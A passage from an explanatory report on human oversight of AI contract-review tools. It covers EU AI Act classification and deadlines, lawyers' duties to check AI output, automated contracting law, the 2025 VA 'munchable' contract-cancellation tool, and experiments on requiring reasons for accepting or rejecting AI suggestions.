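The freelancer example, from the European Commission's *Employment* page, shows how a purchasing department could use software covered by the employment entries without noticing. The entries do not apply when the software compares three consulting companies, but they probably do when it compares three self-employed consultants, and the department may use the same screen for both.

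The classification depends on the purpose the provider intended. Under Article 25, however, a company that changes that purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This could happen to a company that bought a tool for supplier contracts and set it to recommend which employees' contracts to end.

According to the European Commission, human oversight is a duty that comes with high-risk status, and a provider cannot escape that status by requiring someone to approve each output. An exemption covers systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, polish work a person has already completed, or detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, but it never applies to systems that profile people. A vendor also cannot obtain the exemption by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission assesses their combined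 effect on the decision.

An override log could bring a company under Annex III if AI uses it to evaluate staff. The draft guidelines cover AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance, even if the results do not affect pay. If Haddad's employer used AI to score its lawyers on override rates and speed, the scoring system would probably be high-risk, even though the redlining tool was not. A log that no AI uses to evaluate staff would not bring the company under Annex III. The Commission gives the example of an app that suggests busy areas to couriers. The app falls outside Annex III partly because nobody records who accepted or rejected its suggestions.

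These interpretations could still change. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that the Commission scheduled the final guidelines for the end of 2026. The guidelines will not be binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means. But a reversal on commercial contracts is unlikely, because the Commission would have to amend Annex III itself to add them.

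### When the high-risk rules take effect

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules on systems listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those on AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, employers therefore do not yet have to follow Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, even for a tool that recommends whose contract to end.

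If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules will apply only if its design later changes significantly. Contract tools built on language models change often, but the Omnibus does not settle whether replacing the model always counts as a significant design change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even without such a change.

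The duty in Article 4 of the Act already covers ordinary contract tools because it applies to AI systems of every risk class. It concerns AI literacy, meaning the skills to use AI in an informed way. The Omnibus softened this duty, so companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A short course on what the playbook tool can and cannot detect would be a sensible measure, though it would not prove that staff could spot the tool's errors.

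### A lawyer's duty to check

A lawyer's duty to review AI output does not depend on the AI Act's risk classes. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) applies existing rules on competence, confidentiality, supervision and fees to generative AI. The opinion is advisory because each US state adopts and enforces its own rules of conduct. However, state regulators often follow the association's model rules.

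Under the opinion, lawyers may use AI to produce a first draft or analysis but may not rely on it alone for work that calls for professional judgement. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. Haddad could reasonably spend less time checking a suggested comma than a suggested liability cap.

The opinion does not require lawyers to reread everything. In its example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not check them all by hand after testing the tool on a smaller set and finding those summaries accurate. A lawyer who has used a specialised legal tool before may also need to verify less.

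A small test can miss many errors. Suppose a lawyer has 1,000 contracts, checks 50 randomly chosen summaries and finds no errors. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%, or more than 50 faulty summaries among the 950 unchecked contracts. That rate may be acceptable for sorting contracts by renewal date, but not for finding those with uncapped liability. The test also goes out of date when the vendor changes the model.

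Managers must set clear policies on AI use and make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and other staff follow them. The opinion does not require an override log, but a firm accused of poor supervision could defend itself more easily if it had records of what it tested and who reviewed the results.

Later guidance has kept the emphasis on checking. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London dealt with lawyers who had given courts false citations. The judges held that anyone using AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or address a court. They also expected managing partners and heads of chambers to take practical steps to ensure this. A false citation is relatively easy to catch by checking whether the case exists, but nobody could check Haddad's reason for keeping the higher cap that way.

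Professional rules bind lawyers and, through them, the staff they supervise. A purchasing manager who accepts AI redlines without involving a lawyer has no equivalent professional duty, although the employer may impose one.

### Who is bound when nobody reviews the contract

A company whose platform approves agreements automatically cannot normally escape a bad contract by pointing out that no employee read it.

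The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024 as a template, which has no force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because an automated system formed it without a person reviewing each step. The parties may agree on how to attribute the system's actions. If they have not, the law attributes each action to the person who used the system for that purpose, so responsibility does not pass to the software or automatically to its vendor.

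The Model Law also prevents one party from relying on an automated action that the other could not reasonably have expected, if the first party knew or should have known that the action was unexpected. The parties can agree otherwise. If the supplier's software accidentally offered a $300,000 service for $3, the retailer probably could not hold the supplier to the offer. If the software agreed to a 24-month liability cap instead of a 12-month one, the supplier would probably be bound, because a 24-month cap would not alert the retailer to a mistake.

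In most US states, two automated systems can similarly form a contract under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, even if no individual knew about or reviewed the terms.

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a decision of Singapore's Court of Appeal, shows how expensive it can be when nobody overrides an automated program in time. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017, Quoine caused a fault that stopped its own software from placing its usual orders. With few prices left in the market, B2C2's program used its default price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the going rate.

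Quoine's platform then automatically closed the positions of other customers, who bought ether from B2C2 at roughly that price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for around 12 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had mistakenly believed they would be trading near market prices. To succeed, it had to show that B2C2 knew about the mistake. Because a program cannot know anything, the majority examined what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, from writing the program until the trades. The programmer had chosen the default price in case market data ran short, not to exploit buyers' future mistakes. The contracts stood, and Quoine had breached its own terms, which made completed trades irreversible.

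In this case, a person overrode the software only after the contracts existed, and doing so breached them. A company that wants its reviewers to stop bad agreements must let them intervene before the system sends an acceptance. For companies that automate approval, a price limit that makes the system wait for a person would be more useful than a reviewer who checks the log the next morning.

Lord Mance dissented. He would have let Quoine undo the trades because any reasonable trader who learned of the prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. The Model Law's test of what a party should have known is closer to his approach than to the majority's, though the exchange's terms could still have affected the result.

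The majority confined its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Contract tools built on language models do not always behave this way, and their developers do not choose each response in advance. Courts may look instead at what the deploying company knew, including how it set up the playbook. A dated record of why someone approved a rule would then be useful evidence.

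### Does requiring oversight produce it?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and raises two objections. First, people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and often make the combined decision less accurate than the algorithm's alone. Second, requiring oversight makes flawed systems look safe. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and then blame that official when the algorithm goes wrong.

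Green wrote about public decisions such as sentencing and benefits, but the second objection also applies to contracts. If a vendor promises that "a lawyer always decides", responsibility for clauses the tool missed shifts to the lawyer, who may have had 11 minutes to find them. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an interviewee makes a related complaint about people who treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once a human looks over the output.

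Rules can demand evidence that oversight works, and the EU AI Act does this to some extent. Providers must design systems for effective oversight, and deployers must appoint competent people to carry it out. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission is sceptical of review in name only. One of its examples is a ride-hailing company where people formally supervise the pay algorithm but appeals rarely change the outcome. The Commission still classes that system as high-risk.

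Companies have to show less than Green would want. The IAPP advises deployers that an organisation chart proves little and that they need a named reviewer, defined authority, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A company could have all five and still employ reviewers who miss most errors. Better evidence would be the share of planted errors that reviewers catch and the share of sound suggestions they accept, but the Act does not expressly require either figure.

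Green's own proposal is close to this reply. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show empirically that the planned oversight works, then submit the justification and the evidence to public review. The remaining disagreement is that, without such evidence, Green would bar the agency from adopting the system, whereas the AI Act allows a deployer to start using it and monitor the results.

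For contract tools, the evidence for Green's first objection is mixed. Worledge and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can oversee legal AI usefully when the answer is in the files and they have time to look for it. A company could run the same kind of test on its own reviewers with a few days' work, and a regulator or a large customer could ask to see the result.

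## The 2025 contract cancellations at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

Green warned that an official with the final say can make a flawed system look safe. In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals for veterans, defended its contract cancellations by pointing to such officials. An AI tool had marked more than 2,000 contracts as candidates for cancellation, and the department said its employees reviewed them all before deciding which to cut. Unlike most research on overrides, the case involves real contracts, though the decision was whether to end existing ones.

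Accounts of the case often merge two episodes. In February 2025, officials ordered mass terminations from lists that people had drawn up. The AI tool did not exist until mid-March. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces the tool's instructions.

### February: 1,049 contract actions in under 11 hours

The pressure to cut came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting group, then led by Elon Musk. *Facing painful cuts, the VA reported dubious savings to DOGE*, a New York Times investigation by Fahrenthold, Nehamas and Singer-Vine, reports that DOGE wanted VA to cut 10% of its $67 billion in contracts. DOGE staff picked out more than 870 contracts that looked unnecessary, focusing on those categorised as "consulting" or "research".

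On 21 February, VA officials received 1,049 contract actions to review and had less than 11 hours to get approvals and report back, according to Military Times's account of a later review by the department's Inspector General, an independent watchdog. A contract action may be a single order under a larger contract (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*), so the 1,049 and the 870 are not directly comparable. One person would have had 38 seconds for each action. Several offices shared the work, but some still missed the deadline. On 25 February, VA's senior advisers and DOGE representatives told officials to go ahead with the terminations anyway.

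*The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post on the Inspector General's report, describes VA's questionnaire for these reviews. The questionnaire asked whether a contract provided direct care, required specialised skills that VA could not hire, or only bought administrative support such as scheduling. The questions were sensible, but the deadlines left too little time to answer them properly.

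Employees had to justify any contract they wanted to keep. ProPublica obtained an internal email, sent before the AI tool existed, that told staff to send a justification up the chain of command if terminating a contract was "not acceptable". Earlier requests had limited the justification to one sentence of at most 255 characters. Because employees had to respond to save a contract, one could go undefended if its manager was away that day.

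Many employees objected, telling their leaders that the contracts paid for vital operations. The leaders cancelled the contracts anyway, according to records that Fahrenthold and colleagues reviewed. Late on the morning of 25 February, VA Secretary Doug Collins announced nearly $2 billion in cancellations and said the department would no longer pay consultants to make slides and write minutes. Within two hours Steven Lieberman, the acting head of VA's health service, emailed senior officials about more than 100 cuts that could harm clinical trials, cancer care and suicide prevention, and asked them to "please reconsider." At 7:17 the next morning, a top contracting official halted every termination in progress.

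In early March the department announced a shorter list of 585 cancellations. VA (2025) said the career experts responsible for the contracts had been "given the option to stop a cancellation" that they thought would harm veterans. That may be true of the second review, after the halt. In the first round, employees could object, but their objections did not stop the cuts.

VA reversed some cancellations too late to prevent harm. It restored some contracts for the rollout of its new electronic health record, but many of the affected companies had already laid off staff, according to Federal News Network's *VA cuts support work for new EHR after canceling hundreds of contracts* (2025). On 25 February, VA also terminated a contract for auditing invoices from companies that carry out disability examinations, and it reinstated that contract about six months later.

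People had chosen the contracts, so none of these objections was an override of AI. But they show how the department treated objections shortly before the tool arrived.

### How the "munchable" tool worked

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, started work for DOGE at VA on 17 March and finished a first version of the tool the next day, using AI to help write the code. An executive order in February had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in that time.

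The tool sent the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words, twice to an older OpenAI model that VA already had under contract. The first time, the tool told it to extract ten details, including the supplier, the total value and the sum still to be paid, and to write "Not found" for anything missing. The second time, the model also received a list of criteria and decided whether the contract was "munchable", meaning suitable for cancellation.

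The criteria protected contracts for direct patient care, such as bedside nurses, and for "necessary consultants" whose work VA employees could not take over. Contracts "multiple layers removed from veterans care" were munchable, as were services that employees could easily provide. The instructions did not define "necessary consultants". They listed work that employees could supposedly take over, such as call centres, basic IT support and training, but gave the model no information about whether VA had staff free to do it. Even so, ProPublica found that in a third of cases the model's justification for the flag was that VA could do the work itself. VA had a hiring freeze at the time.

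Some instructions contradicted each other. One protected the maintenance of critical medical equipment, while another marked "healthcare technology management", the usual hospital term for maintaining medical equipment, as "munchable". The instructions also exempted audits of medical billing, but the model flagged many audit contracts as "soft services".

The worst example is a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, the hoists that hospital staff use to move patients. The model wrote "Not found" for every detail of the contract, then recommended cancelling it because it found no evidence of "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support". A better design would have let the model answer "cannot tell" and sent the contract to someone who knew what it was for.

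The tool also generated false contract values. It listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Those entries total more than $37 billion, over half of what VA said all its contracts were worth, so adding them up would have exposed the mistake. The correct values were in public databases, and Lavingia said VA staff later fixed the errors.

A reviewer can use such a database to correct a wrong value in a minute or two. Deciding whether nurses could manage without a maintenance contract takes knowledge of the hospital. The tool gave reviewers little help with this, because its explanations were one sentence long and nearly all included some version of the phrase "direct patient care".

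DOGE used feedback only to make the tool flag more. The instructions include "clarifications based on past analysis errors", each of which is a direction to flag something the model had previously left unflagged. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that the tool was not aggressive enough. If developers correct only a tool's failures to flag contracts, its false alarms will tend to increase. The hospital employees who could have identified those false alarms apparently had no comparable influence on the instructions.

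### Who reviewed the list?

Lavingia sorted the results with the munchable contracts at the top and gave the list to VA employees. Lavingia told ProPublica that no contract was terminated "without human review". Lavingia also said that nobody should run the code and simply follow its output. According to ProPublica, the department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, agreed that employees had reviewed everything on the munchable list, and he described the process as careful and involving several levels of staff.

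Many people inside VA, however, told ProPublica that the process was so opaque that they could not tell who made the final decision to end a particular contract.

Both accounts could be true. Someone may have looked at every flagged contract without its manager learning who made the decision or why. "Human review" could mean a hospital engineer spending an hour on the ceiling-lift contract, or an adviser in Washington glancing at it.

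It was also hard to tell whether DOGE or VA's leaders were responsible. Tech Brief's podcast *Inside the DOGE* quotes Lavingia as saying that DOGE "had no direct authority" and that agency heads made the real decisions while letting DOGE take the blame. Green expected agencies to blame the human overseer when an algorithm went wrong. At VA, the department's leaders could blame DOGE, which could in turn blame the department's reviewers.

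It is not clear how much the tool influenced anyone. Lavingia told Fahrenthold and colleagues that DOGE had lost credibility at VA by mid-March, and that nobody seemed to listen when he identified more than 4,000 possible new cuts. That number is about twice the one ProPublica reported and may come from a different version of the list.

ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts that the tool had flagged and VA had cancelled. One maintained a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another paid for tools to measure and improve nursing care. But VA may have cancelled some of them for reasons unrelated to the tool. It also reported cancelling three contracts for maintaining patient lifts after the supplier had apparently gone out of business.

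Reporters had to reconstruct the link between the tool and the cancellations. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* reports that a source gave them the code and some early results on a memory card. They then searched contracting websites to find out whether and when VA had cancelled each contract, and interviewed people who knew what each contract was for.

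### What the Inspector General found

In June 2025 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the Inspector General to investigate. The resulting report, published in September 2026, examined 2,210 contract actions.

| Outcome | Contract actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Terminated | 435 | 20% |
| Terminated, then reinstated | 100 | 5% |
| Never terminated | 1,675 | 76% |

The 435 terminated actions were worth a combined total of about $1.1 billion, according to Military Times. That figure covers their full terms, including money VA had already spent, so the savings must be smaller.

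The Inspector General found that contracting officials received instructions from several people and offices, and lists in inconsistent formats. Bureaucracy Times reports that the same contract action sometimes appeared twice, and that between February and June officials received at least 47 orders to justify, terminate, pause or reinstate contracts. VA did not create a database to track the cancellations until April 2025, after it had ordered, halted and partly reversed hundreds of them.

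The information VA gave Congress was badly wrong. In May 2025 the department reported 446 terminated contract actions worth $120.9 billion, nearly twice the $67 billion it had given as the value of all its contracts. It had never terminated 78 of the 446 and had reinstated another 11. One contract listed at more than $21 billion was worth about $74 million. A contracting official blamed a dashboard that miscalculated values, and another official said some errors came from employees who did not know contracting terms. The AI tool had also inflated values, but neither explanation connects it to the figures sent to Congress.

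Some of the findings favour the department. VA had established procedures for reviewing contracts before ending them, and its contracting officials generally followed federal acquisition rules. The number of proposed terminations fell as the reviews went on, which suggests at least some objections succeeded. By the time of the report, VA had reached settlements on 267 of the 435 terminated actions. It paid nothing on 150 of them and about $10.6 million in total on the other 117. The Inspector General made no recommendations.

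The department told Military Times that the cancellations had "no negative impact whatsoever" on care and benefits. The Washington head of Disabled American Veterans, a charity, was also satisfied in mid-2025 that VA had avoided damaging changes. But ProPublica reports that Benjamin Ambrose, whose job was to fix computer errors that kept veterans from getting their benefits, told lawmakers that nobody was left at VA to do that work.

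Accounts also differ on what VA cut. The Inspector General classed 86% of the terminated actions as consulting. Democratic staff on the Senate committee counted more than 650 terminations in federal databases and concluded that most were for direct services to veterans or critical operations. The two counts cover different sets of contracts, but labeling may also explain part of the gap, since some work, such as a consultant preparing a hospital for a safety inspection, could belong in either category.

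### Why the 1,675 are not rejections of AI advice

Many of the 1,675 contract actions were probably never serious proposals, so the table above is not good evidence that reviewers refused 76% of the proposed cancellations. In July 2025 VA sent Congress a list of 1,664 actions that it claimed it had terminated or was terminating. It had terminated only 366 of them. The rest included 974 for supplies such as prosthetics, surgical implants and wheelchair ramps, and 151 for health care, including nursing homes.

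Many of these contracts had reached their normal end, according to Bureaucracy Times. An official told the Inspector General that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended". Closing an order after the supplier has delivered a wheelchair ramp, for example, is not an override. Mordowanec reports that the Inspector General said only that the actions VA reinstated or never terminated may have been under consideration.

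The figures also mix AI suggestions with proposals from people. Fahrenthold and colleagues found that more than 350 of the contracts VA cancelled came from DOGE's original list, which was older than the tool. The senators had asked specifically about AI, but Military Times reports no finding on it.

Some actions in the "never terminated" row could be cases where officials agreed with a proposed cut. If a manager decided a service was wasteful and let the contract lapse at the end of its year, VA would have stopped buying the service without terminating the contract.

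Calculating the tool's override rate would require its full list of flagged contracts and the decision on each. ProPublica's two dozen matches are a minimum, so they do not give an acceptance rate either.

### What a log could have told Congress

The senators' letter (Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2025) lists what they wanted the Inspector General to examine. An override log with the fields in Haddad's entry on the liability cap, plus a few specific to cancellations, would have covered much of it.

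| What the senators asked about | Log fields that would have helped | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which contracts VA cancelled, reduced or let expire | Contract number, action, date of decision, date the contract ended | Little, if staff kept the log up to date |
| How AI guided the decisions | Suggestion, rationale, model, version of the instructions | How much the reviewer relied on the AI |
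| When and how career experts took part | Reviewer, time shown, time decided, reason | Whether anyone with authority read the reason |
| Whether a plan existed to replace the service | Reason, with the plan attached | Whether the plan would work |
| How the cancellations affected veterans | None | Evidence from hospitals and patients |

According to *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025), VA said its May list had fewer than the 585 contracts announced because winding down a contract can take months. Congress could have checked that explanation if VA had recorded separate dates for the decision and the end of each contract, as in the first row. VA did not send a revised list until April 2026, after the Inspector General had briefed the department. That list was the first to separate terminated contracts from those VA had reduced or chosen not to extend.

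A log would also have made the tool's worst mistakes easy to find. An auditor could have searched for contracts that the model recommended cancelling without finding a supplier, value or description, and the results would have included the ceiling lifts. Sorting by value would have grouped together 1,100 identical figures of $34 million.

But VA could have kept a log as badly as its other lists. For the log to be accurate, staff would have needed to take values from the federal contracting database instead of the AI tool or the dashboard, use the same words for the same actions, and add an entry whenever someone reversed a decision. Without such updates, DOGE's public "Wall of Receipts" continued to list at least 35 VA contracts as cancelled after the department had revived them.

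The same thing happened at the Defense Health Agency, which runs military hospitals. DOGE claimed $1.76 billion in savings from ending one of the agency's technology contracts, but agreed to leave the contract alone after officials explained what it was for. Military Times' *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion by terminating a military health IT* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found no cut of any kind, yet the claimed saving was still on DOGE's website in July 2026. Anyone relying on DOGE's record would wrongly conclude that the officials' objection had failed.

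### Time and authority

VA's staff had 11 hours to review the contracts, and keeping a log would not have given them more time. Timestamps could have proved afterwards that nobody had time to read the contracts, and a reviewer who knew this proof would exist might have felt safer saying there wasn't enough time. But the people who set the deadline already knew how short it was, and they ordered the terminations before all the reviews were in.

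A log also would not have given employees the power to stop a cancellation. In February they objected in writing, but the leaders who could have acted on their objections went ahead with the cancellations. The halt came after Lieberman, who ran the health service, raised the most dangerous cuts directly with senior officials. Public attention may also have helped, since the cancellations were by then in the news and a list of them had leaked.

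Senators and reporters later used the written objections to challenge the department's account. This made the department more accountable, but the objections had not saved the contracts on 25 February.

A different default would have done more. VA could have kept every contract until its review was finished and a named official had approved the termination. Missing the deadline would then have delayed savings instead of ending a service. Leaders in a hurry could still have overruled the default, but only contract by contract and under their own names.

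## An experiment in giving reasons for every acceptance and rejection

The VA's employees had to justify keeping a contract, but not letting it end. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested a more even rule, under which university students had to write a reason every time they accepted or rejected an AI suggestion. These students accepted far fewer flawed suggestions than students who only made the decisions, and about as many sound ones.

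The suggestions concerned coursework, so the findings apply to contracts only by analogy. But the task was closer to contract review than the tasks in most experiments on AI advice, because each student reviewed a list of proposed changes to a text they knew well and decided whether to accept each one.

### Eight suggestions, four of them flawed

The students were taking a data science course at a US university. In class, they had 20 minutes to write a short proposal that took a side in a debate about teaching methods and explained how data could test their view. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then suggested eight revisions to each draft. The researchers had designed four to be sound and four to be flawed. One researcher checked a sample of 152 suggestions and found that 147 were sound or flawed as intended.

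Tao and colleagues randomly assigned the students to three groups. In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and 64 did the same but also wrote a brief reason for each decision. The screen warned that AI can make mistakes. Another 62 students first chose whether to accept all, some or none of the suggestions. A configuration error stopped anyone who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so the researchers used this group only to see how many students accepted everything.

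Each draft received one suggestion with each of four flaws. The contract examples below are invented.

| Flaw | In the student's proposal | In a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | An invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references | A redline that relies on a court decision that does not exist |
| Decontextualisation | An irrelevant source of data | A data-protection clause in a contract for office chairs |
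| Invalid inference | An illogical reading of the possible results | Deleting the customer's right to leave at any time because the customer can already terminate for breach |
| Genre mismatch | Moving the main hypothesis behind a long background section | Moving a duty to pay into the recitals, the introductory statements that usually create no obligations |

A contract tool can also cite a real law that has since changed. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law, including the 2018 amendments to the statute on enforcing contracts. The models did well on established principles, but their rate of confident errors on recent changes was as high as 31.7%. A reviewer who checked only that the statute existed would miss such an error.

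### Fewer missed errors

| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% |

Writing reasons cut missed errors from about 2.6 per student to 1.6, out of four. Acceptance fell significantly for each of the four flaws. The small rise in acceptance of sound suggestions was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out a modest change in either direction.

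The override rate rose from 27% to about 37%. The students rejected more of the flawed suggestions and, if anything, fewer of the sound ones, which does not suggest that writing reasons had made them more suspicious of AI in general. A manager who saw only the override rate might conclude that it had.

The fall in the share of students who accepted everything is less certain. Its p-value is .068, so a gap at least this large would arise about 7% of the time if writing reasons made no difference, which is above the usual 5% threshold. But this fall would not account for most of the improvement. If that share had halved and the other students had chosen as before, acceptance of flawed suggestions would have dropped to about 57%, but it dropped to 41%. Students who were already choosing between suggestions apparently chose better when they had to explain themselves.

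Making students decide on each suggestion separately did not have the same effect. In the group with an "accept all" option, 32.3% used it, and almost as many accepted everything when they had to click on each suggestion. This weakens the case for removing the "Accept All" button from contract software. Separate decisions still produce a clearer log, but reviewers may click through 40 redlines as uncritically as they would accept them all at once. Because of the configuration error, the experiment cannot show whether separate decisions helped students catch particular flaws.

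Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a student would normally see. Tao and colleagues therefore warn against treating the acceptance rates as estimates of everyday behaviour and say that only the difference between the groups is meaningful. Even that difference might shrink in a contract department, because reviewers who rarely find a mistake have less reason to look for one. The researchers did not assess whether the revised proposals were better.

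### What the students wrote

Many of the reasons had almost no content. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", "stronger evidence" and "it's reasonable". Vague approval like this was the most common reason for accepting each of the four flaws. Other students repeated the AI's justification, such as its claim that moving the hypothesis would improve the flow.

Reasons for rejecting could be just as uninformative. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. They were right to reject these suggestions, but an auditor could not tell whether they had noticed anything wrong. Neither comment would pass Lumbroso's test, because neither contains a condition that somebody could check.

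The more detailed reasons revealed a problem that was not visible from the decisions alone. Of the students who rejected the fabricated theory, 24 wrote that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of those gave no other reason. Only 14 mentioned that the theory or its references were wrong. A student who rejects a fictitious source because it is unhelpful may accept the next one if it supports their argument. The same could happen to a lawyer who rejects a redline because the case it cites favours the other side, without checking that the case exists. If the override log recorded no reasons, the lawyer's manager would see only a correct override.

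Students were better at explaining what was wrong with the illogical reading of results. Most of those who rejected it identified the error, perhaps because they could find it by reading the suggestion carefully. They could detect a fabricated theory only if they knew the literature or looked it up. Tao and colleagues therefore suspect that writing reasons mostly helps people who already have relevant knowledge, but they did not test the students' knowledge beforehand. In a contract department, a lawyer who has to give a reason might remember to check whether a statute limits liability caps, but a purchasing manager who has never heard of the statute would not learn of it that way.

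More specific questions might help. Tao and colleagues propose asking students which aspects of a suggestion to evaluate and what evidence to seek before accepting it. A contract tool could ask "What did you check?" instead of "Why?", so that "worth adding" would clearly not answer the question. Bad experiences may also teach people to check. In the Indian study's survey of 380 law students, those who had encountered fabricated citations reported verifying AI output more often. But the students were reporting their own behaviour, and *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* leaves the study of practising lawyers to future research.

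### What 40 reasons would cost

Students who did not accept every suggestion took a median of 120.5 seconds to make all eight decisions without giving reasons and 296.6 seconds with reasons, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. At that rate, giving reasons would add nearly 15 minutes to the review of a contract with 40 redlines, taking it from about 10 minutes to 25. The added time alone is longer than the 11-minute average review in San Diego.

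This is a rough estimate. A redline to an indemnity clause takes longer to understand than a comment on a student's proposal, but an experienced lawyer may need only a few seconds to explain a familiar objection. The extra time includes typing and thinking, and better software could reduce only the typing.

Whether the extra 15 minutes is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong and how serious its mistakes are. Suppose four of the 40 redlines are flawed and writing reasons reduces missed errors by the same 24 percentage points. The reviewer would then miss about one fewer error per contract. If only one redline is flawed, preventing one missed error would take about an hour of extra work across four contracts. That hour is worthwhile if the error would have removed a liability cap from a $300,000 contract, but not if it would have misplaced a comma.

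If a company required reasons only for high-risk clauses, and 10 of the 40 redlines were in such clauses, the extra time would fall below four minutes. The rule should still cover both acceptances and rejections.

Reviewers may also find the extra work unpleasant. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), 24 people used several chatbot interfaces with deliberate obstacles, such as one that hid the answer again after a while. Every obstacle increased mental demand, effort and frustration compared with ordinary ChatGPT. One participant, who lost access to an answer before finishing it, called having to reveal it again "a waste of time". Tao's students wrote only eight reasons, on one occasion, so the experiment was too short to show whether the benefit would last. A lawyer who had to write 40 reasons for every contract might soon start pasting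 in a stock phrase such as "commercial reasons".

### Time, thought or an audience

Writing reasons may have helped because it slowed the students down, because explaining a decision made them think about it, or because they expected someone to read the explanation. A contract department would want to know which. If slowing down is enough, the software could impose a short delay instead of requiring written reasons. If explaining the decision helps, picking a reason code from a list may not work as well as writing a sentence. If expecting a reader helps, the department would need to have someone read the log.

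Tao and colleagues could not separate the effect of writing a reason from the effect of the time it takes. They suggest a further experiment in which some students write something equally long that does not evaluate the suggestion. Students who wrote reasons but still accepted everything took a median of 123 seconds, about as long as the more selective students who wrote nothing, which suggests that extra time is not always enough. However, the students who wrote reasons presumably spent much of that time typing.

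Students who were asked for a reason did not reject more of the sound suggestions. They should have if being asked had also made them suspect that something was wrong with the suggestions.

An older experiment tested delay more directly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds, make their own choice first, or click a button to see the advice, but they did not have to give a written reason. Buçinca and colleagues called the last three designs "cognitive forcing functions", meaning obstacles meant to make people think before they decide.

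When the AI identified the wrong ingredient, participants followed its advice 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% if they faced an obstacle. The effects of the three obstacles did not differ significantly, so a delay may work as well as making people answer first, or the experiment may have been too small to show a difference. Even with an obstacle, participants chose the right ingredient only 27% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 49% for people who answered the same questions without AI. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, the obstacles did not improve accuracy.

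More recent work suggests that thinking before getting AI help has an effect beyond that of waiting. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had 398 people write an essay on the four-day week. In one group, the chatbot would write text for participants only after they had drafted a position and a supporting argument. Each member of another group got the same help after waiting as long as someone in the first group had, however little they had written. Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages, four of them flawed, without AI help.

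The people who had to think first completed these judgements faster than those who had only waited. They detected errors about as accurately and better identified the type of error. This supports asking people to think first rather than just making them wait, but mainly as a way to save time later, since thinking first did not clearly help them catch more errors. Su and colleagues recruited the waiting group after the others had finished, so differences between the recruits could explain part of the result.

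The question a prompt asks may also affect how many errors people catch. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 participants review AI plans and the drafts based on them, some of which contained a planted error. One prompt asked them to identify the plan's assumptions, and another asked what would happen if an important step changed. Participants who considered the assumptions missed fewer errors than those who considered a change, but neither prompt was significantly better than no prompt.

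Ghosh and colleagues' adjusted analysis ranks the assumptions prompt worst for accuracy instead of best. In the same analysis, the tasks with planted errors appear easier, although the raw figures show that they were harder. This looks more like a variable coded backwards than a real reversal, but it makes the study weak support for any particular prompt.

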